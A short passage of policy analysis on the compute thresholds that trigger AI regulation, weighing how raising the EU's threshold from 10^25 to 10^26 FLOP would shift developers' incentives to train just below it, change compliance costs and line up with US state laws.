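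Raising the threshold, say from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would move the notch without removing it. A developer that wanted to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have a reason to use less, but one that wanted 1.15 × 10^26 would. At first, few developers would be close to the new threshold. But if the compute a developer wants doubles every year, one that wants 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP today will reach 10^26 in less than three years.

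If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, compliance would make up a smaller share of the cost of a training run at the threshold. That advantage would shrink if the EU made the duties stricter in exchange for covering fewer models, and would disappear if compliance became ten times as expensive. The new threshold would also match the one in the US state laws. Developers would have only one number to plan around, but crossing it for the first time would bring European and American duties at once.
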